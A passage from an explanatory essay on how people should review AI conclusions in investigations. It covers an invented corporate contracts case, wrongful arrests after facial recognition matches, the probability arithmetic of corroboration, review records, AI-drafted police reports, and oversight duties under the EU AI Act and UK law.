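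The person who decides which gaps could change which claims may share the suspicion that shaped the search. Someone who is sure that A acted alone, for example, will think the finance director's mailbox is irrelevant. The short version of the coverage statement should therefore link directly to the full one, and the defence, or A's lawyer, should be able to read both.

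## Accepting, correcting or rejecting the conclusion

The reviewer in the invented contracts case has now read the threads behind the accusation, found no test supporting the words "high confidence", and learned that the company deleted its email from the month of the first award. She still has to decide what the company may do with the tool's report. Computer scientists sometimes reduce that decision to two options. Punzi and colleagues define human oversight as a function that takes the input, the machine's prediction and the overseer's own expertise, and returns either "accept" or "reject". This suits their example of a moderator who decides whether a forum post is hate speech. But if the contracts reviewer could only accept or reject the whole report, she would have to approve the unsupported claim about a rival's price along with the signed contracts, or reject both.

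### Seven options

| Option | When it fits | Example from the contracts case (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Independent evidence supports the whole claim, and no known gap could change it | "The supplier won all three contracts." The purchasing records prove it |
| Accept in part | Part of the claim survives the checks | A did exclude a rival from the second tender. Nothing yet shows that he did it for the supplier |
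| Correct | The source item shows what the claim should have said | "A told the supplier a rival's price" becomes "A asked the supplier to lower its price" |
| Return for more data | Somebody can still obtain an item that might change the answer | "Nobody else took part" has to wait for the finance director's mailbox |
| Keep only as a lead | The claim justifies an enquiry, but nobody should act on it yet | The forwarded screenshot in which A asks for a favour |
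| Reject | The evidence contradicts the claim, or nothing supports it | "A steered the first contract" |
| Stop using the tool | The cause of the error will produce more errors in other cases | The tool keeps reporting ordinary haggling as a leaked price |

Rejecting the claim about the first contract means that the company is not allowed to use the claim. It doesn't clear A, and the question reopens if somebody finds a backup of the deleted email.

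When a reviewer corrects a claim, the new wording is hers, so a colleague should check it against the message, just as she checked the tool's wording. She should also keep the old wording on file. If reviewers fix errors without recording them, whoever runs the tool won't learn about them, and the tool will seem more accurate than it is.

Keeping a claim as a lead is probably the easiest option to abuse. It lets a reviewer avoid a quarrel with a manager who likes the conclusion, and a lead stays open indefinitely unless somebody sets a deadline. For each lead, the reviewer could write down which enquiry would settle the claim, who will make it and by when. Checking the screenshot requires a call to the supplier. If nobody has made the call by the end of the month, the company should treat the claim as rejected.

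A single wrong conclusion is rarely a reason to stop using a tool. A face search of 16 million people can return mostly innocent people even when it works as designed. A fault that also affects cases nobody has reviewed is more worrying. The New Statesman reports that Essex Police paused its live face recognition after finding problems with the algorithm. William Webster, the UK's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, called the pause "good practice".

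### What is left without the AI output

Police policies on face matches commonly tell officers to corroborate them, but are often vague about what counts as corroboration. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, proposes a test in which the reviewer takes the suggested name out of the case file and asks what reliable evidence still connects that person with the offence. The test also works for other AI conclusions.

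The test removes the AI output, but not all the evidence that the output led to. Suppose police take the fingerprints of a man suggested by a face search and find them on the inside of the burgled window. This is strong evidence because his fingerprints don't depend on his face, even though police would never have looked at him without the search. Reviewers can ask whether an innocent man who merely looks like the burglar would have produced the same result. He wouldn't have left the fingerprints, but an officer could easily have thought the two photographs looked alike, because the software chose him for that resemblance.

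The invented face search left each candidate with about a 3 per cent chance of being the burglar. Suppose a neighbour saw the burglar drive off in a small green van, and the vehicle register shows that one candidate owns such a van. Perhaps 80 per cent of culprits in this position would own the van (some would have borrowed it), compared with 1 per cent of other people. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80:

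- odds before the check: 0.45 / 16 = 0.028
- odds after the check: 0.028 × 80 = 2.25
- probability: 2.25 / (1 + 2.25) = 69 per cent

One register lookup has done far more than the face search could alone. It could also have helped the candidate. If he had no small green van, his chance of being the burglar would have fallen to about 0.6 per cent. However, the result is sensitive to the assumption that 1 per cent of the people on file own such a van. If the true figure is 5 per cent, the probability after the check is only 31 per cent.

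A face match can be correct and still lead to the wrong man's arrest. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a case in which a sex offender contacted an undercover officer through a dating app and sent two photographs taken from another man's Facebook page. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida ran the photographs through its face search, got the name of the man in them, and arrested him. A court then ordered him to live apart from his two children. More accurate software would have made no difference, because the match was already correct. The man's face was the only thing that connected him with the account, and login records might have connected the account with somebody else.

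In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky came close to making the corroboration test a rule. He refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a facial recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the case to continue.

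### Why a lineup can repeat the mistake

Police often try to corroborate a face match by showing a witness the candidate's photograph among several others. If the witness picks the candidate, the police appear to have two identifications, one from a machine and one from a person.

ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) explains what is wrong with using a photo lineup to check a facial recognition match. The software picks a candidate because he resembles the culprit. Police then choose the other photographs, the fillers, because they resemble the candidate. If the candidate is innocent, he will usually look more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a witness trying hard to remember the culprit's face will tend to pick him. The complaint comes from one side of a lawsuit, but this argument can stand on logic alone.

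Such a witness adds little evidence against the candidate. Suppose, in the invented burglary, that a witness would pick the real burglar 80 per cent of the time and an innocent lookalike 60 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.33, which raises the candidate's chance of being the burglar from 2.7 to 3.6 per cent. A second witness with the same memory and the same photographs would raise it to just under 5 per cent. If police had instead found the man through the green van, and he looked no more like the burglar than the fillers did, a witness might pick him wrongly 10 per cent of the time, and the ratio would be 8.

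Jalil Richardson's arrest followed this pattern. Someone sold a stolen vehicle in Jacksonville, and the sheriff's office used face recognition to find a suspect from surveillance footage. The search returned Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, with a similarity score of 85 per cent. The victim and the victim's brother each picked him from a photographic lineup. Richardson spent more than 50 days in jail according to Action News Jax, a local broadcaster, or nearly three months according to the ACLU of Florida. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer produced timesheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina when the vehicle was sold. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

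The sheriff's office rejects the phrase "police AI misidentification". It says that face recognition only suggested a possible suspect, that both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the culprit, and that officers had other information, which it does not describe. A judge found probable cause. The length of the encounter matters, because people remember a face better after 30 minutes than after a glance. But both witnesses chose the wrong man from a set of photographs that included him because face recognition had judged his face similar to the culprit's. Investigators could have found the timesheets without first solving the case, but Richardson says they never contacted him or checked whether he was in Florida.

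Detroit changed its rules after the similar arrest of Robert Williams in 2020. Under the city's settlement with him, police who get a match from a face search must have independent evidence connecting the person with the crime before they hold a lineup. A match and a lineup pick alone are never enough for an arrest warrant. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, describes this combination as essentially "a rigged lineup".

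According to the ACLU of Florida, police had shown a witness a lineup in more than half of the 15 publicly known American cases of wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match. That doesn't show how often lineups go wrong after a face search, because nobody has counted the lineups in which the witness didn't identify the suspect and the police moved on.

### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

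Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman who spent more than five months in custody, came under suspicion because police searched the wrong picture. In April and May 2025, a woman used false identity documents to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the fake IDs through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures from the internet. It returned Lipps as a possible lead, and West Fargo police passed her name to Fargo police.

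Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the banks' surveillance images. *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (MPR News, 2026) reports that Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, explained at a press conference that the person using a fake ID may not be the person in its photograph. Even a perfect match to that photograph would not have identified the woman at the counter.

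Police could have checked the conclusion in several ways. Fargo could have sent the surveillance images to the state's own intelligence centre, whose staff are trained in face recognition. When Zibolski finally did this, in March 2026, the centre identified other possible suspects, according to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. Police could also have asked where Lipps was on the days of the thefts. Her lawyer later found bank records that placed her in Tennessee, and the prosecutor, the detective and the judge agreed to drop the charges, though prosecutors can bring them again.

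The police give a different account of how much they relied on the match. Zibolski told CNN that detectives took further steps "independent of AI" before they sent the case to the prosecutor, but it is still unclear what those steps were. Lipps is now suing for $10 million. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city, in its answer to the lawsuit, denies both that its detective presented her as positively identified and that he did no further investigation. The city concedes that the force had no written policy on face recognition and gave its officers no in-house training in it. The match may not account for all of her time in custody, since Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also concerned unrelated probation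 violations.

Police in West Fargo had the same name from the same software. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports her lawsuit's claim that an investigator there considered her as a suspect but declined to seek a warrant. The West Fargo police confirm that they had too little evidence to charge anyone. Their investigator knew which picture had gone into the search, which put the investigator in a much better position to reject the result than the detectives who received only a name.

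Fargo responded by banning the use of other police departments' face recognition. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) adds that a unit commander must approve each case before a search, and that only state or federal bodies may run it. This will probably help, since trained staff may ask where a picture came from. But a state centre that received only the photograph on the fake ID could also have returned Lipps, so requiring someone to ask about the picture is at least as important as changing who runs the search.

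### Alvi Choudhury and the officers' own eyes

In January 2026 police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, had asked the Hampshire force to arrest him after a search of the Police National Database matched him with CCTV footage.

Choudhury says that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He offered the arresting officers evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but they took him into custody. Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, adds that Choudhury's photograph on file was more than four years old and that he had no convictions. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor and has reason to stress these points, but a detective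 could have checked the distance, the date of the photograph and the meetings without leaving the office.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denies that the arrest was unlawful. According to Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, the force says that investigating officers made "their own visual assessment" that Choudhury was the man in the footage. The officers did review the match, but they looked at the same two pictures as the software, already knowing that it had matched them. No other evidence connected Choudhury with Milton Keynes.

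Someone with an exceptional memory for faces might have helped. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who trains such people, told the New Statesman that Thames Valley has about 40 of them and consulted none. He has promoted their use for years, but in this case the difference between Choudhury and the suspect was apparently visible to anyone. The officers who eventually interviewed Choudhury laughed when he asked whether the suspect looked like him. He went home at about two in the morning, after ten hours in custody.

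### Putting a cost on each mistake

In all three cases the police could have made another enquiry before the arrest. Whether another enquiry is worth making depends on how likely the suspect is to be guilty and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Return to the invented burglar, at 69 per cent after the check on the van. Let a missed culprit cost 1 and a wrongful arrest 20. For 0.3, the police can make a decisive further enquiry, meaning one that settles whether this is the man. If p is the probability that he is guilty, an arrest now costs (1 − p) × 20 on average, because it does harm only when he is innocent. Dropping the lead costs p × 1, because it does harm only when he is guilty. The enquiry costs 0.3 either way:

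- arrest now: 0.31 × 20 = 6.2
- drop the lead: 0.69 × 1 = 0.69
- make the enquiry: 0.3

The police should make the enquiry, which remains the best choice for any probability between 30 and 98.5 per cent. If no further enquiry were possible, they should arrest the suspect only if the probability were above 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

Before anyone looked at the van, when the probability was 3 per cent, dropping the lead had the lowest expected loss of the three options, at only 0.03. The lead did turn out to be worth following, but the police would have to make the decisive enquiry for all 16 candidates, almost always about an innocent person. They need a less burdensome check first. With these numbers, a check as informative as the one on the van is worth making for every candidate as long as the loss from making it is less than about 0.012, a twenty-fifth of the loss from the full enquiry.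 A search of a vehicle register could easily meet that limit.

Few enquiries are decisive. If this one wrongly confirmed one innocent suspect in 20, it would add about 0.31 to the expected loss, for a total of 0.61, which is barely better than dropping the lead. Delay can also be dangerous. Suppose the crime is a kidnapping, missing the culprit counts as a loss of 100, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a guilty suspect will harm the victim during the enquiry. The expected loss from the enquiry is then 0.3 + 0.69 × 0.2 × 100 = 14.1, so an arrest, at 6.2, is better.

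Somebody has to choose how much weight to give a wrongful arrest and a missed culprit, because the weights do not come from measurement. A detective who thought the two equally bad would in effect give each a weight of 1, even if he never wrote down a number. At 69 per cent he would then see almost no difference in merit between the enquiry and an immediate arrest, and slightly above 70 per cent he would make the arrest.

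Lungu and Johnson contrast this with medicine, where the people who calibrate a diagnostic test openly weigh the harm of a missed infection against that of a false alarm. In policing, vendors or agencies set the thresholds quietly. The British police chiefs' decision to lower the threshold on the national database again was a judgment about the harms of missed and false matches. Wilding (2026) reports in *The rise of facial recognition policing* that forces argued the risk was small because a human would make the final decision on any arrest. Choudhury spent ten hours in custody even though a human made the final decision to arrest him.

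The people who decide how serious each kind of error is rarely suffer the consequences. An extra enquiry takes up part of a detective's afternoon, while Lipps says that she lost her home, her car and her belongings. Legislatures and courts should therefore decide how serious a wrongful arrest is, as they already do roughly through standards of proof, and a force should publish the thresholds it derives from their decisions. In the contracts case, the board, with its lawyers, could decide how much worse it is to suspend an innocent manager than to leave a guilty one in his job for another week. It should do so before anyone tells it how confident the tool is about A.

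### What makes rejection possible

A reviewer can understand all of this and still approve everything because her job leaves her no real alternative. The most obvious obstacle is time. Suppose a bank's system raises 400 fraud alerts a day for two reviewers, who each have seven hours to check them. That leaves 2.1 minutes per alert, which is hardly enough to open the customer's file. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the two reviewers can complete 56 a day. The bank can hire another 13 reviewers, raise the alert threshold, or let the other 344 alerts go forward marked "not reviewed". Organisations prefer to call all 400 reviewed, perhaps because the last option looks bad.

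Authority is harder to measure, but a case in Reno, Nevada, shows a reviewer without it. A casino's face recognition system matched a customer, Jason Killinger, with a man the casino had banned. Killinger carried a valid driving licence in his own name. The arresting officer suggested that a licensing department employee might have helped him get it, treating the best evidence of his innocence as a sign of a larger plot. A lawyer in the city prosecutor's office couldn't confirm that Killinger was the banned man and referred the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan, who watched body camera footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. According to court records described in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, she was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion.

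Less dramatic pressures have the same effect. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) observes that people may hesitate to overrule a system in case it later turns out to have been right. A reviewer who rejects a true fraud alert can be blamed personally for letting a thief go, but if she approves a false one, she can say that she followed the system. A manager can partly correct this imbalance by treating a careful rejection as good work even when it proves mistaken.

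The form on her screen can also influence her decision. If she can approve an alert with one click but has to write a 20-minute justification to reject it, each rejection puts her nearly ten alerts behind. Asking for no reasons would be quick but would leave nothing to check later. It seems better to ask for a one-line reason for either decision. To approve an alert, she would name the evidence that supports it independently of the AI output. To reject it, she would name what is missing or contradictory. Approving would then take a little longer than it does now, which would be welcome.

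When a conclusion could lead to someone being detained, a second reviewer should reach her own answer before seeing the first reviewer's, as Stewart and Kukucka propose for face searches. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 30 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only 9 per cent. The actual figure will be higher because a very close lookalike will tend to fool them both. But if the second reviewer sees the first's approval and goes along with it, the figure will be close to 30 per cent, little better than with one reviewer.

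Finally, a rejection has to reach everyone who received the conclusion. By the time the reviewer in the contracts case rejects the claim about the rival's price, that claim may be in a briefing to the board, a letter suspending A and an email to the company's lawyers. Somebody has to correct each document, tell everyone who read it, and give the correction to any AI tool that will draw on those documents for its next summary. Detroit's settlement, ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), applies this to old cases: the police must audit past arrests and warrants that followed a face search, and notify the prosecutor wherever they find no independent evidence.

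Choudhury's case shows what can happen otherwise. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the picture. Five years later the software matched it with a burglar, and Choudhury now has a second custody photograph on file.

### When people overrule the machine

Spanish police rarely departed from VioGén's assessments of domestic violence risk. The EDPS paper describes a similar pattern at Durham Constabulary in England, which from 2017 used a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. HART's scores helped determine whether a suspect was charged or sent to a rehabilitation programme. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. Neither case shows how often police should have disagreed with the tool they used.

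A 2023 experiment that the same paper cites comes closer, because the researchers knew when the AI was wrong. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them incorrect. The radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. They could see the images and had full authority to disagree, so information and authority were evidently not enough to prevent the drop in accuracy.

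People sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. The West Fargo investigator apparently did, as did the lawyer and the detective in Reno and the officers who interviewed Choudhury. All of them had seen something besides the match: the origin of the picture, footage of the other man, or Choudhury himself. Such cases are bound to be underreported, because nobody has a reason to sue when an officer throws away a bad lead. We therefore can't use the known wrongful arrests to work out what share of false matches reviewers stop.

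Overruling a machine can also make the result worse. Punzi and colleagues list both overreliance and algorithm aversion, an excessive distrust of automated advice, as common failings. The EDPS paper quotes legal scholars who warn that combining humans and machines can "foster the worst of both worlds", for instance when human bias undermines a consistent algorithm. The face recognition tests suggest that overruling the software is likely to do harm when there are good portraits of people on file. In those searches, the police software almost always ranked the right person first, while people often make mistakes when choosing among similar faces. A reviewer who rejected the first candidate for another would nearly always have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

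A reviewer who rejects the first candidate would be much safer naming nobody than naming someone else, since the culprit may not be on file. Naming someone else is a new accusation, and it needs as much corroboration as the first.

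## Records, legal duties and responsibility for the review

A review is of little use to the person it clears if there is no record of it. A detective in Reno reviewed the match properly and saw that Jason Killinger was not the banned man. But she was under orders not to write a report, and her conclusion became known only through the court records of his lawsuit.

The four things a reviewer needs (the evidence, stated uncertainty, notice of missing data and the power to reject) are therefore matters of governance as well as screen design. They affect who can contest a conclusion, who is responsible when it is wrong, and whether an outsider, such as a judge or A's lawyer, can tell if the reviewer examined it or only signed off on it.

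### What the reviewer cannot decide alone

A contract signed years ago may determine what the reviewer can see. If the company in the invented case bought a licence that hides the query and the tool's version, the reviewer can't negotiate a better one on the morning of the review. Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, want governments to write transparency into their procurement policies. They want a description that the people affected can understand and a system that outsiders can test. They consider publishing the source code neither necessary nor sufficient in general. Vendors object that this transparency would expose trade secrets. Moore and colleagues reply that secrecy may be acceptable in software that recommends films, but not in a justice system.

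In England and Wales, a single buyer may soon set these terms for every police force. In a January 2026 white paper, the government complains that police buy technology "43 different ways" and proposes central procurement of live facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry* reports that the Home Affairs Committee is examining how police adopt technology and will take evidence until 3 February 2027. A national contract could require every system to log the score and threshold behind each alert, but it could also give all 43 forces the same poorly designed screen.

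Other people control some of what a reviewer needs. The company's lawyers decide which mailboxes she may open. The two reviewers at the bank with 400 fraud alerts a day can't hire the 13 colleagues they need. Whoever set the company's deletion schedule probably didn't consider that it would erase A's email from the month of the first award. A reviewer who lacks something she needs can refuse to sign or sign for a narrower claim, but she should write down what was missing so that the person who could have supplied it has to answer for its absence.

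### A model review record

The record below covers one claim from the contracts case, the one about the second tender.

| Entry | What the reviewer writes (invented) |
|---|---|
| Output and version | Report 2, claim 2: "A had a rival left out of the second tender." Tool version 4.1. Query and settings saved with the report |
| Sources opened | The whole email thread on the mail server (nine messages) and the shortlist for the tender. Read before the tool's report |
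| Uncertainty stated | "High confidence", for the report as a whole. Nobody has tested the tool on claims of this kind |
| Gaps noted | Finance director's mailbox not loaded. Managers' phones never collected. Nobody has yet seen the rival's safety certificate |
| Decision | Accept in part. A excluded the rival. Whether he did it to help the supplier remains a lead |
| Reasons | A's message tells the buyer to leave the rival out. The buyer's reply mentions that the certificate has lapsed, which may be an innocent explanation |
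| Next step | The reviewer will ask the issuer for the expiry date by Friday |
| Time spent | 40 minutes |
| Who reviewed | Her name, and the name of the colleague who checked the claim separately |

An outsider can check most of these entries. A's lawyer could open the nine messages and see whether they support the reasons. If the company later corrects the report, the version number shows which text the reviewer approved. Time spent is a crude measure, but if a record lists 200 messages and four minutes, the reviewer spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each message, and even a non-expert could conclude that the reviewer probably didn't read them all properly.

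A dishonest or tired reviewer can still fill in the form without doing the work, and she can have a language model write her reasons. The software should therefore record which items she opened and when, and whether she wrote down her first view before opening the tool's report. Managers should not turn the time entry into a productivity target, because reviewers would soon learn to enter the expected time instead of the time they actually spent.

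Spending forty minutes on each claim would take too long for all 4,000 marked messages, but the company needs a full record only for the claims it means to use against somebody. The company's lawyers may also object that A could obtain the record and use it in a dispute. This is a reason to keep the record short and factual. But A's ability to use it is also one of the main reasons for having it, because A has the most to lose from a bad review.

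### When the first draft disappears

Police report software raises the same worry about disclosure. Axon, an American body camera company, sells Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer edits the draft and signs it. Draft One originally did not keep the first draft. An Axon product manager said this was deliberate, because the company did not want to create more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors.

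Suppose a signed report contains the sentence "The man threatened the cashier." If those words were in the first draft, the software produced them from a noisy recording, and the defence will want to ask whether the officer checked them. If the first draft had "The man spoke to the cashier," the officer strengthened it, and the defence will want to ask what she remembered that the recording didn't capture. Without the draft, nobody else can tell which happened, and after a few months the officer may not remember.

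The first AI draft differs from an officer's own rough version, which comes from her memory, because it is a separate account of the event that she reads before giving hers. Running the recording through the tool again won't reliably recreate that draft. Axon still has some reason not to keep it, since nobody expects an officer to keep every version of a report she types herself, and the recording remains available to anyone who doubts the final report.

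A log of AI use can partly substitute for a saved copy of the AI-generated text. Mark43's software keeps audit logs of AI-assisted activity, according to The Spokesman-Review. Such a log can prove that an officer used the tool on a particular afternoon, but unless it includes the text, it can't show whether the officer or the AI wrote a word such as "threatened" in the report.

California law requires every page of a police report written with AI to carry a notice naming the program. The officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings went into it. If the tool discards the draft, the department has to save it some other way. Under the law, a draft is not the officer's statement, which should ease some of the fear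 that a disclosed draft will be treated as her own words.

Utah requires less than California. The report must include a notice that it contains AI-generated text, and the officer must certify that she has checked it for accuracy. A defence lawyer in Utah therefore learns that AI was used, while one in California can also compare the AI draft with the final report. The Spokesman-Review notes that the country has no consistent national framework, so in much of it, what is disclosed and kept depends on the department's policy and the vendor's settings.

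### What public defenders need

The Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome. The list of other candidates from a face search could well be such evidence, since one of them may be the culprit. But the prosecutor may not know that there was a search, and can't hand over a list that the police didn't keep.

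For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defence, most of them public defenders, between December 2022 and August 2023. They asked about face recognition, gunshot detectors and software that interprets mixtures of DNA. The software has changed since then, but most of the obstacles the defenders described were legal or practical.

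Defenders first need to know that somebody used the software. Several believed that police had hidden face searches by presenting the later eyewitness identification as the start of the case. Defenders sometimes missed software use that nobody had hidden, because a laboratory report mentioned DNA testing in words that only a specialist would recognise as software output. Moore and colleagues would require the authorities to tell all parties whenever an AI result contributes to a decision.

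A defender who knows about the search also needs the full record of it. One defender told Jin and Salehi that a police system returned about 200 results, and officers were required to keep only a screenshot of the first eight. The others might have included a better suspect, but those results were gone by the time there was a defendant who could ask about them.

Defenders also want to run the software again on their own assumptions. The DNA programs calculate a likelihood ratio by comparing two explanations of a mixed sample, for example that it came from the defendant and two unknown people, or from three unknown people. The ratio depends on which explanations the laboratory chose. If the defendant's brother was at the scene, the defence will want one explanation to include him, because siblings share a lot of DNA and a comparison with strangers can overstate the evidence against the defendant.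 Some defenders said that laboratories tested only the prosecution's explanation. Asking for another run was risky, because the laboratory might tell the prosecutor and reveal the defence's plans. One defender suggested that laboratories could avoid this by routinely testing several explanations.

Treating a face match as a lead protects suspects if it makes police look for other evidence, but it can hurt them in court by making the match harder to challenge. American judges hold hearings on whether evidence is reliable enough for a jury, but only for evidence that the prosecution wants to use at trial. If the prosecution presents the witness who picked the defendant from a lineup and describes the face search as merely investigative, the defence may have no hearing at which to challenge the search. One defender asked judges to extend these hearings to investigative uses, and most refused.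 The Kentucky judge who let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed did examine an uncorroborated match, but in a civil case after the arrest. A better rule would let police call a match a lead only if they also disclose it.

Later defendants may learn nothing from even a successful challenge to software evidence. Defense lawyers described cases in which prosecutors or companies withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered an attractive plea deal, when a judge was about to allow a close examination of it. The lawyers accepted these outcomes because their duty was to their current client, though some had mixed feelings.

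All of this takes money and time. Defenders said they needed independent experts, who are scarce because many work for the vendors or the government. An office that could afford its own experts called the difference "night and day". Jin and Salehi also cite a 2019 report that some public defenders in New Orleans had until recently handled so many minor cases that they had seven minutes for each client. A complete review record would help such a lawyer more than the source code would, because she could read it in the time available.

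These accounts come from one side, because Jin and Salehi did not interview judges, prosecutors, police or vendors. Some of them would no doubt describe the same cases differently. But the 192 candidates disappear regardless of anyone's motives.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

American defence rights mostly apply once there is a case. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the makers and users of a system before then. Most of these duties apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Those uses include remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from CCTV. They also include police use of tools to evaluate the reliability of evidence, to profile people during an investigation, or to assess the risk that somebody will offend or become a victim.

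A company's tool can be high-risk under the Act if it monitors how employees behave or informs decisions about dismissing them, so the invented contracts tool probably would be. The Act exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring. It doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for national security, so it doesn't cover many intelligence analysts. Its list of police uses doesn't include software that only drafts reports.

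Some tools on the list can avoid the high-risk class if they do only narrow or preparatory work. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, having a person approve every output doesn't qualify a tool for this exception if that person can't in fact overturn the output.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed here. When they apply, four articles will matter most to a reviewer.

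Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. This minimum is a reasonable start on a review record, but it omits the reviewer's reasons and the inputs that matched nobody.

Article 13 requires the provider to give the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and how to interpret its output. These instructions should help with uncertainty, but Article 13 doesn't require a coverage statement for each conclusion. A company could have complete instructions for the contracts tool while its reviewer didn't know that nobody had loaded the finance director's mailbox.

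*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints Article 14, which covers human oversight. The system must allow the people overseeing it to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest demand, because awareness may not prevent the bias. The radiologists who became less accurate when the AI was wrong might all have known about it.

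Article 14 also bars deployers from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate. Police face searches are an obvious use for a second reviewer, but a government may remove the requirement there. The argument for the exception is speed, for example when officers are looking for a kidnapped child. That argument is much weaker for a burglary that happened weeks ago, and a national law could easily treat the two cases differently.

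Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Police may not make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on the output of a search of recorded images. This comes close to requiring corroboration, but "solely" could still allow a decision when an officer has only looked at the same two photographs and agreed with the output.

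Six months is a short time to keep records in a criminal case. The Act didn't apply to Angela Lipps's case, but if police had deleted the log of her face search after six months, it would have been gone within about a month of her release, before her lawyers could make much use of it. Agencies should keep the log for as long as the conclusion could still lead to a charge, conviction or lawsuit.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

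British law already has a test meant to distinguish a real review from a token one. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. If such a decision seriously harms someone, police must normally tell that person about it and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved. A police force could therefore try to claim that it owes a suspect less because an officer glanced at the AI's conclusion. The suspect would have to argue that the glance was not meaningful, which is difficult without a record of what the officer looked at and for how long. The rule also applies only to decisions, and police can say that a face match is just a lead and that the decision came later, when a human made the arrest.

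Facial recognition has no statute of its own. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) acknowledges that to understand the legal basis for facial recognition cameras on a high street, someone would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and local police documents. It also says that police have more discretion over facial images than over DNA and fingerprints, and that there is no specific statutory oversight of how they use facial images.

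The government now plans to change this with a law on police use, independent testing for bias, and a legal code of practice, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November. In extreme cases, a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government's formal response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), adds that the framework will cover other public bodies and that the watchdog will take over the functions of existing oversight roles.

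The Home Office's announcement doesn't specify what an officer must look at or write down before accepting a match. It quotes a former head of counter-terrorism policing who welcomes "a real police officer making the final decision", though an officer also made the final decision in Alvi Choudhury's case.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but has many questions about it. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice, which safeguards will be in the law itself and which only in the code, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. When he published the statement on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. Webster had earlier warned against reducing policing to "the automated execution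 of algorithmic outputs", as The Stack reported.

Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against facial recognition, objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability if police breach them. It wants the government to stop expanding the technology until the new safeguards exist. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that a consistent theme in the 13,845 submissions to the consultation was that such technology should be exceptional rather than routine. The data protection regulator is less critical. ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports responsible use by police and says data protection law should remain central to governing it. That seems wise, because the existing rule on meaningful involvement isn't limited to facial recognition and would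 also cover a fraud score.

### Who takes the blame

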